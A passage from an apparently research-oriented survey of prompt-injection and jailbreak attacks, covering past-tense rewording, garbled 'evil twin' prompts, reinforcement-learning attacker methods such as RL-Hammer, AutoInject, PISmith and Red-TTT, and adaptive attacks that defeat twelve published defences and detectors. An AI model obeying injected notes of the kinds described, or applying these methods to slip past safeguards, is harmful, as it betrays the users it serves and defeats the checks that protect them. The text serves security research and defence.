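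Others present the attacker's task as a prerequisite of the user's own. Suppose a user wants a summary of a web page, and the attacker has written on the page that the summary can't be completed until the reader gives the number 42. Obeying the page then looks like a way of helping the user, so the model doesn't have to choose between the user and the attacker. In terms of the hierarchy, the model mistakes a misaligned instruction for an aligned one. A blanket rule against such steps would make agents less useful, because real web pages do have prerequisites. A shopping agent, for example, may have to click "next" or choose a delivery date.

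A third kind contains no overt order. It is a note about policy or procedure, such as one stating that all answers in this archive take the form of the number 42. Because the note contains no command, a model trained to ignore commands in documents may still treat it as information about the task, and information in a document is supposed to affect the answer. For example, if a price list says that its prices exclude tax, a good assistant takes that into account. The note about 42 differs only in that it is false and serves someone else's purpose, and the model can't tell either from the note's grammar.

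The polite request that Wallace and colleagues' attacker model found is closer to something a user might add to a question. It contains no claim of authority and no attempt to cancel earlier instructions, so a model that has learned to detect those signs would miss it.

### The past tense

Changing the tense of a harmful request can decide whether a model refuses it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about the past. As a harmless example, a model that won't give the number 42 might answer when asked which number people used to give. A single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o, compared with 1% for the direct requests.

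They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and also tried the future tense. GPT-4 judged the responses:

| Target | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The exact rates depend on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rates in the same experiment were 65% for GPT-4o and 50% for o1-preview. The o1 result comes from a retest that Andriushchenko and Flammarion added when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. They note that many of o1's responses were less specific and would have been less useful to an attacker.

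Besides changing the tense, the rewriting turned a command to write something into a question about how people had written such things, which is a different and often milder request. The future-tense versions were also questions about an activity at another time, but they worked less well on every target, so the past tense probably has an effect of its own. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the models treat questions about history as more innocent, or that the refusal training contained more hypothetical and future requests than historical ones.

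They also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, then tested it on the other 50. With refusals making up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model refused 22% of harmless requests on similar subjects, up from 3%. With refusals at 2% of the data, it refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still succeeded 24% of the time.

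Grammar can also mislead models when they have no reason to refuse. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained open OLMo-2 models on facts such as a place's country or a work's genre, with each kind of fact always in its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, although the sentence now meant something else. When they used the pattern from a different kind of fact, accuracy fell to 40%.

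Random words in the right pattern produced the original answer only 13% of the time, so the pattern is not enough by itself. Shaib and colleagues also built the link between pattern and subject into the data on purpose, and ordinary training data would probably produce a weaker link. But they found signs of the link in models they had not trained, including GPT-4o, and used it to get around refusals.

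### Evil twins

If recognition depended on grammar alone, scrambling a prompt would ruin it. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found garbled prompts that affect a model in nearly the same way as a normal one. They measured the difference between an original prompt p* and a replacement p by the responses they lead to:

distance = E[ log P(r | p*) − log P(r | p) ]

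Here r is one of the model's responses to the original prompt, and the average is over many such responses. The distance is zero if each response is as likely under one prompt as under the other. To find a twin, the program collects 100 responses to the original and uses GCG to search for a prompt that makes them as probable as possible. The best version of the search started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt.

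On 100 ordinary prompts to Vicuna, the garbled version was closer to the original than GPT-4's readable guess about 92% of the time. One original asked for two ways to aerate soil. GPT-4's guess, which asked how to aerate soil in a garden, was at a distance of 19.4 from the original, while the garbled version was at 3.7. This is partly because the garbled version still contained the fragments "aerate soil" and "two ways", while GPT-4's guess left out the number two.

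The twins also worked on models that were not used in the search. GPT-4, as judge, gave its top score to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. The surviving English words must account for some of this transfer. The strange fragments also matter, since replacing random tokens damaged the twins more than it damaged the original prompts.

None of these prompts was a jailbreak, but they help to explain why jailbreaks exist. Models can follow requests in forms that no developer would think to include in refusal training. A search can therefore succeed by finding a form that the model understands but was not trained to refuse.

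### Weighing the explanations

The effect of wording has three main explanations: models may rely on surface cues such as style and position, their training data may have gaps, or the text itself may be ambiguous about who is speaking and what they want.

If surface cues decide whether a model obeys, rewording a text without changing its meaning or source should alter the model's behaviour, while attributing the same words to a different source should have little effect. The injection experiments support both predictions. Rewording the imitation reasoning cut its success rate from 61% to 10%, and moving users' messages under the markers for tool output barely changed how the models represented them. The swapped turns in Wang and colleagues' experiment also support this explanation.

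Gaps in the training data should make a model fail on particular wordings, and adding examples of those wordings should fix the failures. The past-tense study fits this well, because a few hundred examples protected GPT-3.5 Turbo against requests it had not seen in training. The hierarchy's success against kinds of attack left out of training is harder to explain this way, unless the new attacks shared recognisable features with the old ones. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that they may have.

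If ambiguity causes the failures, models should do better when told plainly which text is which. GPT-4 did on Zverev and colleagues' test, and so did all six models in Geng and colleagues' study when the rules had labels. But in Ye and colleagues' experiments, the markers already identified the source correctly, and the models still mostly followed the style. Ambiguity can't explain those failures, because a person who understood the markers would not have been in doubt.

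The explanations based on surface cues and on gaps in the training data partly overlap. A model learns to rely on a surface cue when the cue and the intended rule agree on nearly all of its training examples, and it fails when a search finds a wording on which they differ. More varied examples and stronger signals of who is speaking can help. Neither would settle whether the model should follow a note in a document that might be a genuine policy. The model would have to know whether the note was true and whether the user would want it applied, and the text it has been given often does not contain that information.

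## 2025 and 2026: attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Suppose an attacker has found a note that makes an agent answer 42 when it reads a certain web page, and now wants the answer to be 17. A search like PAIR would have to start again, but an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning can write good notes even for numbers that weren't in its training. Most of the work is then done during training, and a new goal may need only one candidate note.

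Perez and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning in 2022, but the chatbot it targeted was easy to attack. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, October 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains an attacker to write prompt injections against commercial models with defences. Two related methods followed, AutoInject in February 2026 and PISmith in March.

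Chen and colleagues' AutoInject instead trains a fresh copy of the attacker for each combination of a user's task and an injected goal, while the attack is under way. Training a copy on one goal does not help with the next, although an attacker can reuse the wordings that the copy finds.

### One exact action

A graded compliance score can guide a jailbreak search step by step, but it is less useful for an injection. Suppose the goal is to make an agent write 42 in cell B7 of a user's spreadsheet. With one wording, the agent says it would be happy to help but writes nothing. With another, it writes 42 in B6. Both responses are more compliant than ignoring the command, but a program that checks B7 gives all three a 0.

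Methods designed for jailbreaks have often done poorly at injection. InjecAgent is a public test in which an agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. On this test, Wen and colleagues found that GCG, even with access to the model's weights, succeeded 32% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, while a hand-written template succeeded 46% of the time.

AgentDojo, another public test, is harder and more realistic. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (a bank, a travel service, an office and a Slack workspace), each combined with several injected goals. The agent can use every tool in the setting and must fill in details such as the recipient of a payment. Chen and colleagues tested 80 of these combinations on the small open model Qwen3 4B and report success rates of 23.0% for GCG, 36.6% for TAP and 42.5% for AutoInject. GCG's result supports their argument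 that compliance is the wrong thing to optimise, but TAP is also a jailbreak method and trails AutoInject by only about five combinations.

RL-Hammer jailbroke GPT-4o on 99% of harmful requests but succeeded on only 51% of AgentDojo's injections. Resistance to injections does not account for the whole gap, because the agent completed the attacker's action only 63% of the time even when Wen and colleagues gave it the instruction as if it came from the user.

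### How GRPO learns from a group

All three methods use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. Some older methods need a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several candidates written for the same goal. If r_i is the reward of candidate i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

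Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the effect, up to a limit on how much one round can change the model. Standard GRPO also penalises the model for drifting from its original way of writing.

In a group of eight with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure has one of about −0.38. Other groups work out as follows:

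| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from those eight queries. (Software adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

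Against a resistant target, this happens in nearly every round, which is known as the sparse-reward problem. If the untrained attacker succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the chance that a group of eight contains a success is 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%, so roughly 124 rounds out of 125 are wasted. An attacker with 260 tries would have a 77% chance of never seeing a success. Wen and colleagues found that plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B but stayed near zero against models with defences.

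### RL-Hammer: practising on an easier target

RL-Hammer tries each candidate on both the hard target that the attacker wants to break and an easier one, Llama 3.1 8B. A candidate earns partial reward for succeeding on one target and full reward for succeeding on both.

Suppose an attacker is trained against an easy target and a hard one, each worth half the reward. If three of eight candidates succeed against the easy target and none against the hard one, the three have an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77, so the attacker starts to learn to write injections. If one of the three also succeeds against the hard target, its advantage is +2.12 and that of the other two drops to +0.71. The attacker then learns to prefer wordings that succeed against both.

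Training on the easy target first and the hard one later did not work. An attacker trained only on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded every time on that model but never on GPT-4o, and further training on GPT-4o still produced almost no reward. An attacker trained on both models from the start reached a 98% success rate on GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues had noticed that an attacker trained on the easy model sometimes found strategies that also worked on a hard one, but only around the middle of training, before it overfitted to the easy model.

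They also removed the penalty for drifting from the original model. Perez and colleagues had used such a penalty to keep their questions varied, but in RL-Hammer even a small one lowered the final reward. Without it, each trained attacker used a single pattern for nearly every goal, such as polite requests in one run and stern orders in another. Sometimes the pattern was a few fixed sentences around the goal, which anyone could reuse without the trained model.

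Rewarding variety directly helped little. Depending on how Wen and colleagues measured variety, the attacker learned to change capital letters or add irrelevant questions while repeating the same basic injection. Its variety scores still improved greatly, which would mislead a developer who looked only at them.

The attacker, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on 310 InjecAgent goals and tested on 100 new ones. With a separate attacker for each target, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-4o, 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, 83% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 77% on Claude 4 Sonnet and 72% on GPT-5. No hand-written template exceeded 5% on any of these models. The paper's text claims at least 80% on every target, but its own figures for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 are lower. It also reports that RL-Hammer could evade all four injection detectors in the study.

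### AutoInject: comparing failures

AutoInject looks for information in the failures themselves. Its attacker is a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which writes a short string to add to a fixed injection. A second model, usually GPT-4o mini, compares each new string with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work. The total reward is

R = α · (injected action done) + β · (user's task done) + γ · (estimated probability)

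The weight γ shrinks during the search, so the real results matter more later. The attacker can leave out the β term if it can't tell whether the user's task succeeded.

Suppose all eight candidates fail and their estimated probabilities are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If nothing else in the reward differs, the top candidate has an advantage of +1.67 and the bottom one −1.67, so the attacker can still learn from these failures.

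This signal could be misleading. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so probabilities only a tenth as far apart would give exactly the same advantages. A comparison model that gives the candidates nearly equal probabilities therefore affects training as strongly as one that gives them very different probabilities. The comparison model also isn't given the target's response, so the attacker may partly be learning which wordings GPT-4o mini rates as persuasive.

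Chen and colleagues report that, with 260 queries per combination of tasks, their attacker had a success rate of 58.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash across AgentDojo's 949 combinations, compared with 23.6% for the best hand-written template. Against GPT-5 nano, a small version of GPT-5, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%.

### PISmith: keeping variety and rare successes

Even after the first success, training can go wrong. The attacker may start writing near-copies of the candidate that worked. If they all succeed or all fail together, the advantages are zero again, and the attacker is no longer trying anything new. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, describe this as a collapse of entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its choices:

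entropy = −Σ p · log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. With eight equally likely tokens, the entropy is about 2.1. If one of the eight has a probability of 99%, the entropy is below 0.1.

PISmith rewards the attacker for keeping its entropy high, and the reward is larger when few candidates succeed. The reward applies only when entropy falls below a set level, because constantly rewarding randomness would turn the injections into gibberish.

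PISmith also gives rare successes more weight. With one success in a group of eight, the success normally has an advantage of +2.65, and the seven failures have a combined advantage of −2.65. Yin and colleagues argue that the success should count for more, because it reveals a real weakness, while a failure gives little idea of what to try next. PISmith therefore multiplies the success's advantage. A multiplier of four raises it to +10.6 and leaves each failure at −0.38. The multiplier shrinks to one as successes become common.

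Neither change helps until at least one candidate succeeds. PISmith relies on varied attempts to find that first success. RL-Hammer requires an easier target with similar weaknesses, and AutoInject requires a model that can estimate which failed attempts came closer to succeeding.

The two changes work best together. Against an open model trained to resist injection, plain GRPO succeeded on an average of 5% of attempts. Adding only the entropy reward raised this to 57%, adding only the multiplier raised it to 9%, and adding both raised it to 87%. On InjecAgent with GPT-5 nano as the target, PISmith succeeded on 95% of single attempts, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer, 11% for plain GRPO, 8% for TAP and 1% for PAIR.

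AgentDojo was again harder. Against GPT-5 nano, an attacker trained on the benchmark's office tasks succeeded on 24% of single attempts across the whole benchmark. With ten attempts, it succeeded on 38% of combinations. After Yin and colleagues added training tasks from another benchmark, these figures rose to 52% and 75%. The target was the same, so the first attacker's low success rate was partly due to its limited training.

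PISmith's 24% success rate in one attempt also exceeds AutoInject's 11.5% in up to 260 attempts. The comparison is rough, because PISmith's attacker is larger and some of its training tasks came from the benchmark. But the result fits the idea that practice on many goals helps an attacker with new ones.

### Is a template a fair comparison?

AutoInject's main results compare a search that gets up to 260 tries with a template that gets one. The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from better wording, because the extra tries alone could produce a large gap. For example, if a target obeyed a plain injected command 0.5% of the time whatever the goal, 260 tries would achieve about 73% of goals.

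Chen and colleagues ran a fairer test. They used a random search that changes 30% of the best string's tokens at each step and keeps the new version if it scores higher. It had the same scoring and the same number of queries as AutoInject, but no trained attacker:

| Target | Best template, one try | Random search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
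| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (bank tasks only) | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |

On the first three models, random search achieves more than four-fifths of AutoInject's gain over the template. On the other three, it achieves about a third or less, so the trained attacker seems to matter more there. Random search has the same success rate, 34.04%, on both Gemini models. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, and an error would affect the most impressive comparison in the table.

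The paper is also inconsistent about the fixed injection that AutoInject adds its strings to. The main text describes a direct command, which by itself succeeds 0.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An appendix describes the template that succeeds 23.6% of the time. If the appendix is right, some of AutoInject's successes were due to the template.

A more detailed comparison used only the 144 combinations from the simulated bank, with GPT-5 nano as the target:

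| Method, with up to 260 tries | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 13.9% |
| Random search | 16.0% |
| Untrained attacker | 17.4% |
| Untrained attacker with comparisons | 19.4% |
| Trained attacker without comparisons | 25.0% |
| Trained attacker with comparisons | 36.6% |

With 144 combinations, a difference of two or three percentage points could easily be chance, but the gap between 17.4% and 36.6% is much harder to explain by chance. On GPT-4.1 nano, the untrained attacker reached 90.5% and the full method 97.7%. Training the attacker seems worthwhile mainly when successes are rare.

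The comparison with evolutionary search is fair for a small attacker, but it does not show that training is better in general. Chen and colleagues gave their version of evolutionary search the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and 260 queries as AutoInject. Nasr and colleagues had used the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro to write candidates and allowed 800 queries. A stronger model might write good candidates without any training.

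RL-Hammer's results leave out a different kind of effort, the queries used to train each attacker. In the test, an attacker uses only one attempt per goal, as a template does, but it was trained on 310 goals, with eight candidates per goal and 40 passes through the data. That comes to about 99,000 candidates, each tried on at least two models. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might notice so many hostile queries and ban the attacker. Templates also came from trial and error, but nobody knows how many versions their writers discarded.

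Whether the comparison is fair depends on its purpose. A developer checking whether an agent is safe should care that a search succeeds on 58% of combinations, however many tries it takes, because a low success rate for templates would be falsely reassuring. To attribute that success to reinforcement learning, though, a researcher needs to compare the search with others that had the same budget.

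GPT-5 nano completed more of the users' tasks under attack by AutoInject (90.2%) than with no attack (80.4%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for leaving the user's task intact. But their measure counts a task as done if any successful injection also left it complete, so the agent often had many chances to finish it. Those extra chances could account for much of the improvement.

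### How well the attacks transfer

Attackers trained on one commercial model sometimes worked on another, but the results varied a great deal. The table shows RL-Hammer's success rates on InjecAgent, with Llama 3.1 8B as the easy target in every case:

| Attacker trained on | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 63% | 72% | 18% | 17% |
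| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

The attacker trained on GPT-5 worked fairly well on GPT-4o, but the one trained on GPT-4o almost never worked on GPT-5. An attacker trained on GPT-5 mini succeeded 92% of the time on that model but never on GPT-5, so even a smaller model from the same family can be a poor substitute for training on the target itself.

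Chen and colleagues trained AutoInject and RL-Hammer on GPT-5 nano and compared how well their attacks transferred. AutoInject's strings came from five combinations in the simulated bank. On eight other combinations from all four settings, these strings succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48.3% on GPT-4o mini, compared with 0% and 25.0% for RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5 nano itself, with 25.0% to AutoInject's 10.0%, but only because two of the eight combinations were from the bank and resembled its training data.

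Eight combinations are too few to establish how well either method transfers. In a second test, with one injected goal and all 16 of the bank's user tasks, AutoInject's rate was 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45.0% on GPT-4o mini. The significance tests compare repeated runs on the same few combinations, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would do on others. In the test with eight combinations, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 6.7% of the users' tasks when attacked with the transferred strings, so many users would probably have noticed a problem.

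Some of the strings that transferred were variants of one meaningless sequence of words, which AutoInject produced repeatedly. The best variant worked on 70 of the 949 combinations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none worked on more than six with GPT-5 nano. The attacker may have taken the sequence from examples in its instructions, which Chen and colleagues had asked Claude to generate. They attribute AutoInject's lead over random search to its more coherent strings, which is hard to reconcile with the transfer of meaningless ones.

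RL-Hammer's injections, by contrast, stayed readable without any reward for fluency. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having started as an ordinary language model. They added a format requirement because some runs otherwise produced endless repetition.

### Learning which edit to try next

Reinforcement learning can also train a small program to direct a language model without changing the model itself, much as Zymet and colleagues' bandit did. *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for jailbreaks. At each step, the program chooses one of five operations: rephrase the wording, shorten it, expand it, combine it with another or generate a similar one. GPT-3.5 Turbo carries out the edit, and the program sends the result to the target model.

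An earlier method had the same five operations but based each choice only on the current wording. TrailBlazer also records previous steps, including the operation, the reward, and whether the target refused. Suppose the target refuses to give the number 42 after the program shortens a request, but starts discussing nearby numbers after the program expands it. TrailBlazer can use both results to choose the next edit. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the earlier steps that seem most relevant to the current wording.

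TrailBlazer's reward depends on how closely the target's answer resembles one from a model without safety training, so the attacker gets a graded signal that injection attackers usually lack. An answer could resemble the reference without being useful, so a separate judge decides whether the jailbreak succeeded. Yoon and colleagues report that the history alone raises the success rate, and that weighting it reduces the number of queries.

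### Training during the attack

An attacker trained in advance normally stops learning when the attack begins. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presented a jailbreak method that keeps changing the attacker's weights during the attack. For each harmful request, the method starts with the original attacker and runs 15 rounds of eight candidates. After each round, it updates a small set of added weights, which it discards before the next request. AutoInject had already done something similar for injections.

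Red-TTT gets around the sparse-reward problem by grading the target's replies. The reward combines a classifier's confidence that the jailbreak succeeded with ratings of how specific and convincing the reply is, so partial compliance earns some reward.

The method also changes GRPO's advantage, because an attacker needs only one success and does not benefit from a better average. With n candidates and a positive number β that grows during the attack, the new advantage is

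A_i = exp(β · r_i) / Σ exp(β · r_j) − 1/n

where the sum runs over all n candidates. Suppose that eight candidates have rewards of 3, 2 and six zeros. Standard GRPO gives the top two advantages of +2.14 and +1.24, so it encourages both. With β = 2, the new formula gives them +0.74 and about −0.01, so it encourages only the best. Red-TTT also reuses the best candidates from earlier rounds, so that the attacker does not forget them.

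Hu and colleagues tested three kinds of attacker on four targets, using 200 requests from HarmBench. With 120 candidates per request, Red-TTT succeeded on 72.4% of requests on average, compared with 55.9% for the same attackers without updates. It raised the success rate in all 12 pairings of attacker and target by 9 to 23 percentage points, even when the attacker had already been trained on jailbreaks by reinforcement learning.

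PAIR and TAP averaged only about 14% and 15% with the same number of candidates. Both could use the target's replies, while the attackers without updates just kept writing new candidates. This fits the finding by Chao and colleagues that starting over often helps more than making a long series of revisions.

The budget of 120 excludes the queries Red-TTT makes when it uses the target model to rate replies. These extra queries probably don't explain the whole improvement. Hu and colleagues tried a much larger budget for only one pairing, with Llama 3 8B as the target, and the attacker without updates needed about 17 times as many candidates to match Red-TTT.

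Red-TTT's gain appears to depend on its settings. In one pairing, it succeeded on 66% of requests, compared with 49% without weight updates. Success fell to 50% with GRPO's usual advantage, 46% without the reused candidates, and 50% with 30 rounds of four instead of 15 rounds of eight. The method also helped in the other pairings, so the settings don't seem to suit only one target. But someone who merely added weight updates to an existing attack might see no improvement.

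The same classifier is also used for the reward and the final test, so the attacker could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Hu and colleagues had a separate Gemini model judge one attacker's results, and Red-TTT still performed better.

### How old the targets are

By October 2026, many of the models in these studies were old. RL-Hammer's newest targets were Claude 4 Sonnet, from May 2025, and GPT-5, from August 2025. AutoInject and PISmith tested mostly small commercial models, of which GPT-5 nano was the most resistant. TrailBlazer's targets were open models with 11 to 20 billion parameters. Red-TTT used Llama 3 8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

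DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the only one of these targets from 2026, and Red-TTT tested it only for jailbreaks, so none of the studies measures how well a trained attacker can inject commands into a 2026 model. Results from older models may not apply to newer ones, because developers now use similar attackers in training, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6.

Newer agents can also be difficult to test with existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before it acted, while AgentDojo is designed for agents that act at once. They suggest that training agents to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions could be a useful defence.

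## Since October 2025: published defences tested again with adaptive search

By late 2025, the developers of many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection had reported attack success rates near zero. *SecAlign* (2024), for example, introduced a way to train models to ignore injected commands and claimed strong security even against attacks found by optimisation.

Most of the low attack success rates reported for published defences came from tests that were too easy. Some researchers replayed a fixed set of known attacks, while others ran a general-purpose search such as GCG or TAP with a small budget and without adapting it to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and reported success rates above 90% against most of them.

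Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues had bypassed all eight injection defences they tested, as *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) recounts. The pattern is much older in research on image classifiers, where people would publish a defence and a variant of a known attack would soon break it.

### A fixed attack and the best attack

Let x₀ be the template in a static test, with the goal filled in, and let M be the target together with its defence. If the reward r is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, the two kinds of test measure

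static rate = average over goals g of r(M(x₀), g)

adaptive rate = average over goals g of [ max over x of r(M(x), g) ]

where x ranges over the candidates that the search tries for that goal. A developer can bring the first rate to zero by training the model to ignore one template, and the model may respond to every other wording as before.

If x₀ is among the candidates, the adaptive rate can't be lower than the static one, apart from random variation. However, *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that runs an adaptive search against injection defences, sometimes gives a lower rate than a static template. Its search starts from known attacks but may not return them unchanged, and a blunt command can work better than a subtle one against a weak defence. Because a real attacker could use the blunt command, *AutoDojo* recommends taking the result of whichever attack succeeds more often against each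 target.

Nasr and colleagues measured both rates on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. Their evolutionary search kept its best candidates in a grid, much as Rainbow Teaming does. The medians in the table leave out scenarios where the search failed.

| Target and defence | Static template | Adaptive search | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
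| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| GPT-5 mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

GPT-5 mini had a static rate of 0% without any defence. A developer who added a useless defence to this model and tested it with the template could truthfully have reported that no attack succeeded.

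### Twelve defences

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are both defences that change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. According to the paper, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure seems to come from using Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model that already resists the attack template. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly changed the success rate of static attacks.

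The 95% doesn't hold for GPT-5 mini, where the search's success rate fell from 75% without Spotlighting to 47% with it. That drop is larger than sampling error on 80 scenarios would explain, although the search also varies a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues still conclude that these defences add no robustness, and they expect a larger budget to bring high success rates on GPT-5 mini too.

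Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist injection. They had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search reached 96%. The training raised the number of queries behind a typical success from 14 to 37, which makes little difference to an attacker who can make a few hundred.

For some of the other defences, Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning. They gave it the method section of each defence's paper, following the old security principle that a test should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The attacker succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, which adds optimised protective text to the prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers. Huang and colleagues' gradient attack had reached 25% against Circuit Breakers a year earlier. The trained attacker also succeeded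 in every case against StruQ, an earlier training method for resisting injection.

The adaptive attacks also got past all the detectors in the study, though some were harder to evade than others. Even when nobody was attacking, two of the detectors each reduced the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

The paper describes four kinds of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and attacks by people. Nasr and colleagues did not test any defence against all four. They chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, and used gradient search only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. One working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but the success rates are less useful for ranking the defences, which were tested against different attacks on different benchmarks.

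The study also left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL. These make an agent commit to a sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text, so a command on a web page can't add an action. The attack would have been certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit fewer tasks, because an agent often can't plan its next step until it has read something. But the results for the 12 defences the study tested are no evidence that a plan-then-execute defence would fail too.

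### Five hundred people and one search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with 20,000 dollars in prizes and more than 500 participants. Participants typed injections into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%), with up to 800 queries per scenario.

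This comparison counts a scenario as a success for people if any participant solved it. If 300 people attempt a scenario and each has a 2% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^300, or 99.8%, even though nearly everyone fails. But the search had only one run per scenario. If each new run had a 20% chance of solving a scenario the search had missed, ten more runs on each of the nine missed scenarios would solve about eight of them on average.

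Three people individually attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. This comparison is still slightly unfair to the participants, because they put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The competition showed that a working injection existed in each of the nine scenarios where the search found none. A developer who had run only the search would have counted those nine as safe. However, the competition doesn't establish that people are better attackers than the search.

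Success rates per submission are harder to interpret. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting. These rates don't show that Spotlighting made the model easier to attack, because different people may have attempted the two challenges. The prizes also rewarded short injections, so people who had a working one kept resubmitting trimmed versions, each of which counted as another success.

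### When the search fools the judge

An adaptive search optimizes whatever score it receives. When a model assigns that score, the search can raise it either by getting the target to obey or by finding replies that the judge model misgrades, and the score doesn't show which happened.

Suppose a target should never give the number 42, and a model judges whether a reply reveals it. With one kind of wording, the target gives the number 1% of the time. With another, it writes a long passage about a mysterious number without naming it, and the judge wrongly counts 20% of these replies as revealing the number. The second kind scores twenty times higher, so the search produces more and more of it. By the end, the search may report a success rate near 20%, even though the target never says 42 in response to these wordings. The judge's error rate on ordinary refusals might be far below 1%, so checking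 the judge on those beforehand would not reveal the problem.

AgentDojo largely avoids this problem because a program checks whether the agent took the injected action. Nasr and colleagues used a model there only to guide the search. Their jailbreak tests had no such check, and the reward included a safety classifier's score, which the attacker could have learned to exploit.

They therefore checked by hand every attack that the judge had marked successful. The search never receives the human reader's verdict, so it can't learn to fool the reader. But this check doesn't find successful attacks that the judge missed, and it can't recover the queries that the search used on fooling the judge. The competition partly addressed missed successes by letting participants appeal, and human judges found cases where the automatic check had been wrong.

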